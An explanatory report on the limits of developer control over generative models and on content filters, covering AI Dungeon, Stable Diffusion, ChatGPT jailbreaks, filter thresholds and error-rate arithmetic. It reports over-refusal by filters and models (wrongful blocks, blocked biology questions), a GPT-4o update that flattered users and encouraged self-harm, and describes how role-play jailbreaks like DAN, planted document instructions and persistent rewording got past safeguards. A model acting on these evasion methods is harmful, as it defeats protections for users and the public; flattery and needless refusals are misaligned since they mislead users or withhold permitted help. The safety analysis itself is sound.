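# Why developers cannot fully control what generative models produce, and how far filters can stop illegal material

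## What does a developer still control once a generative model is in use?

A generative model is a trained system that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an input. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the popular image and video generators all run on such models. Before release, the organisation that trains a model, its developer, decides which data the model learns from, which behaviour the training rewards and who gets access. After release, other people supply most of the input, and some of them want things that the law or the developer's own rules forbid. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

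### How a model arrives at an output

To train a language model, a program hides words in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model until it gets good at supplying them. According to Wang and Barocas (2025) in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, the defining trait of generative AI is that the model is trained only to complete its own training data, yet can do many jobs that nobody trained it to do.

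The finished model takes all the text in its input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If c is the whole input and x₁, x₂, x₃ are the successive tokens of an output x, then

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

Everything in the model's input, c, affects the result, whoever wrote it, and the same input can give different results on different days. Image generators work differently inside, but they also involve chance, so the same words produce different pictures.

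A generative model has no list of permitted outputs, and nobody could write one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is a common size, allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of just 100 tokens. The developer can train the model further on examples of good answers and of refusals to bad requests, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. This rarely reduces an output's probability to exactly zero, because the standard formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, though many products discard the least likely tokens before drawing one.

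Models can still give harmful answers after safety training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small safety-trained models on 313 openly harmful requests. The test used no jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

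These percentages depend on an automatic judge that marked the answers. If the judge raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, it would wrongly flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 draws each. Olmo's low figure suggests that this judge errs far less often than that. The models are also much weaker than the ones behind the big commercial products, and the researchers tested them without filters. Still, it is clear enough that safety training made harmful answers rare, but how many occur depends on the number of requests. If one request in a million leads to a harmful output, a service with a million requests a day will produce one a day on average, and a service with a billion will produce a thousand. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a good result on one phrasing is weak evidence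 about another.

### One request, from training to use

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) uses the example of a parent who asks a chatbot for a funny invitation to her daughter's birthday party. Suppose she uses a party-supplies shop's app, which runs on a model the shop rents from a large AI company. In the paper's terms, the AI company is the developer, the shop is the deployer, the parent is the user, and the families who get the invitation are recipients. The paper defines a deployer as the party that fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular use. Many deployers now rely on written instructions instead, and the word commonly covers any organisation that builds a model into a service for others. A company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

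Months before anyone uses the app, the developer chooses the training data and trains the model to rank the instructions it will receive. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then the deployer's, then the user's. Deployers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can override a larger set of defaults. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a similar ranking, though a looser one, because it reserves some protections for users that a deployer cannot remove. (Anthropic calls deployers "operators", and OpenAI calls them "developers".) Training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI concedes that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors".

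The shop that deploys the model writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. These tell the model to be cheerful, keep its replies suitable for children and under eighty words, and talk only about parties. The AI company does not write these instructions, but it binds the shop by contract, since deployers have to accept a usage policy. Deployers who accept Anthropic's policy take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms.

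The parent then types her request and uploads an email from the venue with the address and opening hours. Both become part of the input, though she wrote only the request. If the email contained a sentence addressed to an AI system, that would go in as well. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information and not as commands. This is a sensible aim, but again training can only make it more likely that Claude will do so.

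When a generative model is in use, the software draws tokens without anyone deciding what it produces at that moment. A content filter, which is a separate check, can block a request before it reaches the model or a result before it reaches the user. Depending on the product, either the model's developer or the company offering the product may have set the filter.

The parent decides what happens to the invitation afterwards. Hacker and colleagues imagine busy parents who glance at the text and send it off. The developer can see less of this last step than of any other because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model rarely has information about a user's full situation, intent or later use of the output. The same eighty words would be part of a crime if a stranger sent them to children he had no legitimate reason to invite, but nothing in the text would show this.

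### Three routes to the same model

How much of this chain the developer can control depends on how people access the model. They may use the developer's own app, or another company's product that sends their requests to the developer's servers through an API, a connection between the two companies' software. The developer may also release an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and alter. The usual safeguards are much more effective on some of these three routes than on others.

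| Safeguard | Developer's own app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | In force | In force | Lasts best, but further training can supply what the developer left out |
| Refusal training | In force; the developer can update it | In force; the deployer can relax some defaults | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| System prompt | The developer writes it | The deployer writes it, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs the model writes it or deletes it |
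| Input and output filters | The developer runs them | The developer fixes some; the deployer chooses others | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Account monitoring | The developer sees each account | The developer sees the deployer's account, and single users only if the deployer identifies them | The developer sees nothing |
| Reports to authorities | The developer holds the records | The developer can report what it detects; the deployer usually knows who the user is | Only a host or deployer could report |

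API access needs the most qualification, because the developer leaves some safeguards to the deployer. Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreak attempts. In recent models these are all off by default, because Google reasons that the model's own training covers most uses. Deployers cannot turn off protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers deployers a free, optional moderation filter and recommends, but does not require, that they attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that without these identifiers, the company cannot tell an abusive user from the deployer's other users, so it may have to block the whole organisation or nobody.

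Much of the work of dealing with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) falls to the deployer. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes deployers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. It advises them to look for known and new CSAM, consider banning offenders, and register to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, or to a local hotline. A useful report includes details such as network addresses and device identifiers, which the deployer holds in this arrangement. These measures depend on the deployer's willingness to help. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing a model while it runs and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use, but that this readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user is not especially capable.

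A developer has far less control over a model once others can download its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs such a model can trivially disable an external filter, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The developer also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month.

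The choice of training data lasts longest, because a model that never learned something is harder to turn to that purpose than one that learned it and then learned to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, found that *Deep Ignorance* (2025)|

 filtering made open-weight models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods that developers apply after the main training. The benefit is uneven. Casper and colleagues report that it holds up when developers leave out a whole field of science, and much less when they try to filter out a tendency such as toxicity.

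### What a single-task system offers instead

Older AI systems mostly did one job, so "control" had a fairly definite meaning for them. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes a fixed set of facts about a borrower and returns a score. Wang and Barocas explain that such a system suits testing because its builders know what it is for, can specify the inputs it will meet, and can check it against past cases held back from training, so that another tester with the same data gets the same result. The model can still be badly wrong or unfair about a borrower, but it can't write something defamatory about them because it only produces scores.

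A generative model has no single purpose to test against, so evaluators use collections of sample tasks, which are often unlike what people do with the model. A deployer's instructions or fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour after the test.

Deployers can recover some of the older kind of control by making their systems less general. OpenAI suggests having users choose from menus instead of typing freely, and returning answers from a set of checked material instead of generating new text. The party shop, for example, could commission forty invitations and have the model only choose among them. This would be very safe, but the shop would then have little need for a generative model.

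### What "cannot fully control" means

Developers can reduce the number of prohibited outputs from a generative model, even if they cannot predict every output or prevent every prohibited one. This is true even of open-weight models, over which developers have the least control. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) compared three generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found markedly less sexual use of the version whose developer had filtered sexual content out of the training data. This is a correlation, and people who wanted sexual images could keep using the earlier version, so the total number made worldwide may have fallen by less.

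Developers can predict how often a model will fail much better than they can predict any single output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a given bad behaviour, and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. By extending that curve, they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. A developer may therefore have a fair estimate of how often unsuitable outputs will occur without knowing which users will receive them.

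A developer can prevent prohibited outputs without predicting what users will request. The shop with forty ready-made invitations prevents all of them without knowing what parents will type. So a model's unpredictability does not by itself prove that its developer must let some illegal material through. It is harder to prevent all such material while the model still answers open-ended requests from strangers, and the record there is mixed so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that attacks using planted instructions were succeeding less often than before, but that skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

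## How soon did users get round the first restrictions?

Users got round the first restrictions on generative models within days. People were using leaked copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion before its public release. This section covers AI Dungeon in 2021, Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and ChatGPT from November 2022. OpenAI ran the models behind AI Dungeon and ChatGPT on its own servers, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion.

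### AI Dungeon, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in late 2019 on an early OpenAI model that anyone could download, and 100,000 people played in the first week, according to *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* in Utah Business. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, told the magazine that developers of an ordinary game start with nothing and program every possibility, while developers using AI start with everything possible and have to work out how to add constraints.

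The game's constraints were minimal at first. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that players complained within days that the game brought up sex unprompted, and that in its early months some warned online that it wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because the remaining text relied on analogy and euphemism.

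In July 2020 Latitude moved AI Dungeon to GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service. This made OpenAI the developer and Latitude the deployer. Latitude's version was fine-tuned on examples that, according to an announcement on AI Dungeon's behalf, came from the game's own data. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired found that OpenAI had exempted Latitude.

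Latitude and OpenAI disagree about who identified the problem first. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children, and then approached OpenAI. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system found such stories in April and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. The accounts could both be true, since Latitude could see what players published and OpenAI could see the traffic to its model. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, later recalled that an "uncomfortable amount" of that traffic had turned into sexual fantasies, according to GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*. On either account, players had already been posting warnings for about a year.

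OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit these stories and let Latitude choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would cut it off, so it rushed to build its own filter and switched it on without warning on 26 April 2021.

The filter was hard to get right because many players used the game for sexual stories about adults, which Latitude allowed. One player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand adventures, and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. Latitude first used a blocklist of forbidden words and phrases, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). Players got a warning if they mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a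 flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

The first version also banned accounts automatically, sometimes by mistake. The player and the model wrote each story together, so forbidden text could have come from either. Community members found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. The game therefore kept producing forbidden content, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. This is Latitude's version, written after it had changed its main supplier, so it has a motive to share the blame with OpenAI. But it has no such motive to admit that its own data was bad,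 so that part is easy to believe.

Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. If a flag looked correct, they might then read the same player's other stories, which upset people who had treated the game almost as a diary. On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about a hundred excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor working for a supplier of OpenAI's data-labelling company. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI improve its detection of sexual content about children. Latitude says it did not know that OpenAI had shared the stories and had not given permission.

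The strict filter clearly drove some players to a rival outside OpenAI's oversight. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks of the filter's introduction. NovelAI, a competitor that used an open model, attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server in a few days, before it had a test version. Nobody knows how many of them wanted the prohibited stories and how many objected only to strangers reading their private writing.

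In August 2021, Latitude adopted a workable fix. It stopped reading private stories and agreed a new arrangement with OpenAI, which Techdirt describes. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would handle it, more slowly, so the player could carry on as long as the request met Latitude's narrower rules. Latitude later dropped all flags and bans for private single-player games. AI Dungeon now limits the model instead, to stop it from producing content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children, and players face no penalty when the model reaches those limits.

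### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public on 22 August. At the time of the first release, the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received the code, and that the model lacked the filters of OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the safety filter was added to the research version only three days before the public release. This left researchers very little time to find the filter's faults.

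Before Stable Diffusion's official release, 4chan users made nude images with a leaked copy, according to the AI news site ActuIA. They did not have to defeat the filter, because the model worked without it. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that users could "readily" adjust the filter's settings.

The same announcement gave the filter's purpose as removing images that "may not be desired by the model user". This is reasonable, since someone who asks for a picture of a beach may want accidental nudity removed, just as some AI Dungeon players were presumably glad of safe mode. But such a filter offers very little protection against users who don't want it. It also left gaps for users who kept it on, since Rando and colleagues found that it covered sexual images but not violence.

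Stable Diffusion spread quickly because it could run on a good home graphics card and make a picture in seconds. A week after the release, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) described a web interface that people could install at home, a Photoshop plug-in under development and instructions for running the model on a Mac. None of these tools was meant to do harm, but their makers now decided whether to include the filter, and users could override that choice.

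Stability AI placed duties on users through its licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach and Esser, 2022), which allowed commercial use but prohibited, among other things, using the model to break the law, spread false information or discriminate against people. Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence, and anyone who built a service on it had to show the licence to the service's users. A company with customers and a bank account has good reason to comply with such terms. An anonymous person making images at home has much less reason, because nobody else sees the images.

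This kind of release still has some merit. Rando and colleagues could examine the filter only because its code was public, and they complained that OpenAI gave no comparable details about DALL-E's filter. The Stable Diffusion team accepted that its filter was far from perfect. Rando and colleagues wanted future developers to release models in stages, document their safeguards and name a contact for people who find flaws. They also thought that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

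### ChatGPT, from 30 November 2022

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank answers to the same question, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used that model's scores to adjust the chatbot. This made the chatbot more likely to refuse inappropriate requests. A content filter then warned about or blocked certain kinds of material.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It also expected the filter to let through some prohibited items (false negatives) and block some permitted ones (false positives). The company planned regular updates and offered users who reported problems a chance to win up to $500 in credits.

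Reports of users getting round ChatGPT's restrictions appeared soon after its release. Alba (2022) described the chatbot's first days, when more than a million people signed up in less than a week, in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*. Steven Piantadosi, who runs a language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, got ChatGPT to write a program that rated only White or Asian men as good scientists. OpenAI had changed the response by the time Alba wrote about it. The AI Incident Database also lists a 2022 report in *The Times* that developers had tricked ChatGPT into giving bomb-making instructions.

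The best-known early jailbreak came from a 22-year-old student, who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the prompt asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, and in that role ChatGPT answered questions it would otherwise have refused. During a role-play, the most probable reply is usually one that continues it. OpenAI's training had made refusals likely when users asked such questions directly, but it did not reliably produce refusals when the questions were part of a story.

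Within days, some users found that the trick no longer worked. They changed the wording until it did, and numbered the new versions like software updates. By February 2023 they had reached version 5.0, which went viral. It added an invented penalty for dropping the role, because simply asking the model to pretend was no longer enough.

OpenAI declined to comment on this jailbreak, so users could only guess that it was patching what they found. But Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, had told the Post in December that updates to the product were now weekly. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI also revised its guidelines for ChatGPT that month to include lessons from the launch. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Willison) quotes an account from *MIT Technology Review* of how the repairs worked. OpenAI had one chatbot attack another, and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's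 training data in the hope that it would learn to ignore them.

This kind of training takes many examples, even though a model that learns to avoid one insult also becomes less likely to produce similar ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared ChatGPT with a project by Redwood Research, which had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood needed about 6,000 examples of bad responses to halve how often they occurred. If every further 6,000 halved the rate again, 60,000 examples would cut it to about a thousandth of the original, and some failures would remain. Nobody knows whether the halving would have continued. OpenAI could collect far more examples than Redwood, but it also had many more kinds of bad answer to deal with.

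More refusals were not always an improvement. In February 2023, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had wrongly refused some requests and wrongly answered others (Fortune, 2023).

OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, had stronger restrictions. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported that a role-play trick that worked on the original ChatGPT model worked only occasionally on GPT-4. By then, however, Alex Albert, a student who ran a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, had been sent a different trick that could get weapon-making instructions out of GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expected "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks stop working as models change and people find new ones. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later identified five shared jailbreaks that succeeded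 about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

People disagreed about whether the public should be doing this testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that users give bad answers a "thumbs down". Piantadosi was disappointed that the company was making users responsible for the problem, and wanted it to seriously examine its training data and goals. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, saw public testing as one reason to release the models, and said that the company was considering paying people who found weak spots. Meanwhile, OpenAI warned, suspended or banned users who kept trying to get prohibited content.

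Brockman had a point, because a million strangers will think of things that a company's testers would not. But in Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury called the process of finding and fixing flaws "scattershot". People found a flaw, it spread on Twitter, and it might then get fixed if it was bad enough or its finder was influential. This works tolerably well for embarrassing answers, which people enjoy sharing, but someone who gets illegal material out of a model has good reason to keep quiet about it.

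### Who could repair what

All of these safeguards were first attempts. Latitude built its filter in a hurry, Stable Diffusion's arrived three days before the public release, and OpenAI expected ChatGPT's to make mistakes. Their failures show who was in a position to notice a problem and act on it, but they are not evidence of how strong today's safeguards are.

Users usually noticed first, and either complained, as with AI Dungeon, or showed off, as with ChatGPT. OpenAI could also check for itself, but it didn't start doing so effectively for AI Dungeon until 2021. Stability AI couldn't see what people made on their own computers. Forum posts prove that people made nude images with the leaked model, but nobody can say how many they made or how many were illegal.

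OpenAI had the most power to act. It could change ChatGPT for everyone, and it could force Latitude to act by threatening to withdraw GPT-3. Latitude could filter the game and retrain its own version of the model, but it could not clean the data OpenAI had used to train the original. Stability AI could improve only its next release.

OpenAI could block a particular wording within days, but role-play in general still got round the restrictions for months. Latitude had a filter running soon after OpenAI's demand, but did not reach an arrangement that players would accept until August, more than three months later. No repair ever reached downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion. Even a fast repair prevents only future bad outputs. A few days is quick enough for an offensive poem, but too late for a fabricated nude picture of a real person that is already on a forum.

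The harm fell mostly on people who had not asked for anything prohibited. AI Dungeon players lost accounts and privacy. Workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI to train ChatGPT to avoid it, as *Time* reported in January 2023. Stable Diffusion had no limits on realistic pictures of real people, so anyone with a photograph online could appear without consent in an image made by a user whom neither they nor Stability AI could identify.

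## How does a content filter work, and what mistakes must it make?

AI Dungeon's first filter looked for forbidden words, while Stable Diffusion's compared each picture with a fixed set of concepts, so they made different kinds of mistakes. Some newer filters use a language model to check each item against the rules. All of these filters produce false positives and false negatives, and whoever runs the filter has to decide how many of each to accept.

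### Word lists, classifiers and judges

A word list like AI Dungeon's is the simplest kind of filter. It is fast and costs almost nothing, and anyone can see why it blocked a particular text. But it ignores context, so it can block harmless text. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which programmers use for stopping a computer process. A word list also misses harmful text that doesn't contain the listed words.

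Classifiers can do better because they learn from examples. People label thousands of items as permitted or prohibited, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels reasonably well. OpenAI offers deployers a free classifier that accepts both text and images. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag.

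*GLiGuard* (2026) examined a classifier's apparent errors on five test sets and found that a meaningful share came from doubtful labels in the test data. In one case, the classifier was marked wrong for not flagging a person's account of flipping over the handlebars of a bike and bending two fingers. Among the real errors, false positives mostly came from alarming words in harmless contexts, a weakness the classifier partly shares with word lists. Misses mostly came from jailbreaks and from harmful requests inside elaborate fiction.

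A developer can also use a language model as a judge, by giving it a written policy and an item and asking whether the item breaks the policy. This makes the rules easy to change, since the developer can edit the policy instead of collecting new labels. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this job. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. A judge may also fail to follow the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied broad ideas about safety instead of the stated rule, and flagged harmless items that the rule allowed.

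Two language models given the same instructions can make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked several models the same question about the same 1,400 or so items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, fairly old models, and some of the items came from deliberately tricky test sets. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini did much better, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones.

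### Stable Diffusion's filter, step by step

Rando and colleagues worked out how the filter in Stable Diffusion v1.4 operated by reading its code. After the model made a picture, the filter ran it through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into vectors, here lists of 768 numbers. CLIP is trained so that the vectors of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The filter then compared the picture's vector with 17 fixed vectors, each representing a forbidden concept.

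The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If v is the picture's vector and cᵢ is the vector for concept i, then

cos(v, cᵢ) = (v · cᵢ) / (‖v‖ × ‖cᵢ‖)

The filter blacked out the picture if, for any of the 17 concepts,

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

Each concept had its own threshold tᵢ, between 0.18 and 0.22. The adjustment a was normally 0 but rose to 0.01 if the picture was close to any of three further concepts, all depictions of children. So a picture that scored 0.185 against a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass that test, but the filter would block it if it also seemed to show a child.

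The developers had published the 17 vectors without the words they represented. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through CLIP and looked for matches, identifying 15 of the concepts exactly and the other two approximately. All 17 were sexual, so the filter let violent pictures through. These included violent pictures of children, because the three child concepts only made the check for sexual content stricter.

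The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), which nobody had chosen or would have guessed from the list of concepts.

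That was in 2022, and the big image services now use more elaborate checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a system that can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate model then checks the text and any pictures going in, and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI trained this model to reason about intent and content policies, so it can judge much more than closeness to 17 fixed points.

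Text filters have changed too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage filter. While Claude works on a reply, a small classifier called a probe scores numbers that Claude has already computed internally, so it adds very little computation. If the exchange looks suspicious, a stronger classifier reads the request and the reply together, because a reply in disguised language can look harmless on its own. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the filter on Claude Opus 5 also covers files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger it with a document that somebody else wrote.

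### Where to put the threshold

Most of these filters compare a score, s, with a threshold, t, and block anything above it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use the standard definitions of the two error rates, which for such a filter come to this:

false-negative rate = share of prohibited items with s ≤ t

false-positive rate = share of permitted items with s > t

For a given classifier, lowering the threshold t catches more prohibited items but also blocks more permitted ones. The only exception would be a classifier that scored every prohibited item above every permitted one. No classifier can do this if the same words are dangerous from one person and useful from another. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

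A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Wu and colleagues tested 18 filter models on the same requests. The models' F1 scores, which drop if a filter misses a lot or wrongly blocks a lot, ranged from 40% to 91%.

Developers can first choose an acceptable refusal rate, then check what still gets past the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's two-stage filter, sets thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The first stage takes little compute and can raise far more false alarms, because it sends suspicious conversations to the second stage instead of refusing them. In one version, it sent on about a tenth of all traffic.

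Anthropic chose differently for Claude Fable 5, a powerful model that it released in June 2026. It feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. It calls the probably harmless questions that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". In August Anthropic announced that an update had cut these diversions by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, not just changed its threshold. It said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether more harmful requests now get through.

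Adding another layer of checks can also reduce prohibited output while increasing wrongful refusals. OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). With only the filters on, the system produced prohibited output in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused in 5.9%. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut prohibited output to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%.

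### A billion requests a day

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong nearly every time it blocks something, if illegal requests are rare enough. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is illegal, and its filter catches 99% of the illegal requests but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the lawful ones. Each day the filter would block 9,900 illegal requests and about a million lawful ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be lawful.

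| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit requests (10,000) | 9,900 | 100 |
| Lawful requests (999,990,000) | about 1 million | about 999 million |

About 100 illicit requests get through, and about a million lawful ones don't. The share of blocks that are correct is

9,900 / (9,900 + 999,990) ≈ 0.0098

or roughly 1 in 100. Catching every single illicit request would hardly change this. To make half of its blocks correct, the service would have to cut its false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

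How much a million wrongful blocks matter depends on what follows each block. If the user only gets a slightly weaker answer from another model, the mistakes may be acceptable. If every block led to a ban or a police report, about 99 in 100 of those bans and reports would be mistakes. Staff could check each block first, but at 30 seconds per check this would take more than a thousand people working eight-hour days.

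The invented rate of 0.1% is realistic for a narrow filter. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05%. That system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Broader filters block much more. *PGuard* (2026) tested its own filters on harmless text requests from real traffic, and they blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% on average. Both Qwen3Guard models in the same test blocked more. At a billion requests a day, 4% would mean 40 million wrongful blocks. When requests combined text with other media such as images, the filters blocked only 0.1% to 0.6% of the harmless ones.

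A service can also make wrongful blocks less annoying. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game now generates several possible replies to each move. If the filter blocks one, the player gets another and may never notice the block.

### A thousand attempts

The same filter looks much weaker against one person who keeps trying. If each attempt gets past it with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

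1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 63%. After 5,000 attempts it is over 99%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. But a filter may reliably recognise some kinds of request however often people repeat them. Suppose half of all persistent users want something the filter never misses, and the other half want something it misses 0.2% of the time. The average miss rate is still 0.1%, but only about 43% of all persistent users would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

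But people reword failed attempts and copy jailbreaks that work, as ChatGPT's early users did, so the thousandth attempt may have a much better chance of succeeding than the first. The value of p also varies greatly between filters. Anthropic's testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on its two-stage filter.

Account bans and rate limits reduce n. If the service bans an account after ten blocked attempts, each account has about a 1% chance of success, and a thousand attempts would take about a hundred accounts. A limit of 20 attempts a day would spread a thousand attempts from one account over 50 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic accepts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it probably can't prevent every jailbreak that works across many requests. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them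 at scale. The company keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests.

A rule like this also counts wrongful blocks, which don't fall evenly on everyone. If the 0.1% in the example did, a lawful user would make about 10,000 requests before being wrongly blocked ten times, and few people would lose an account unfairly.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

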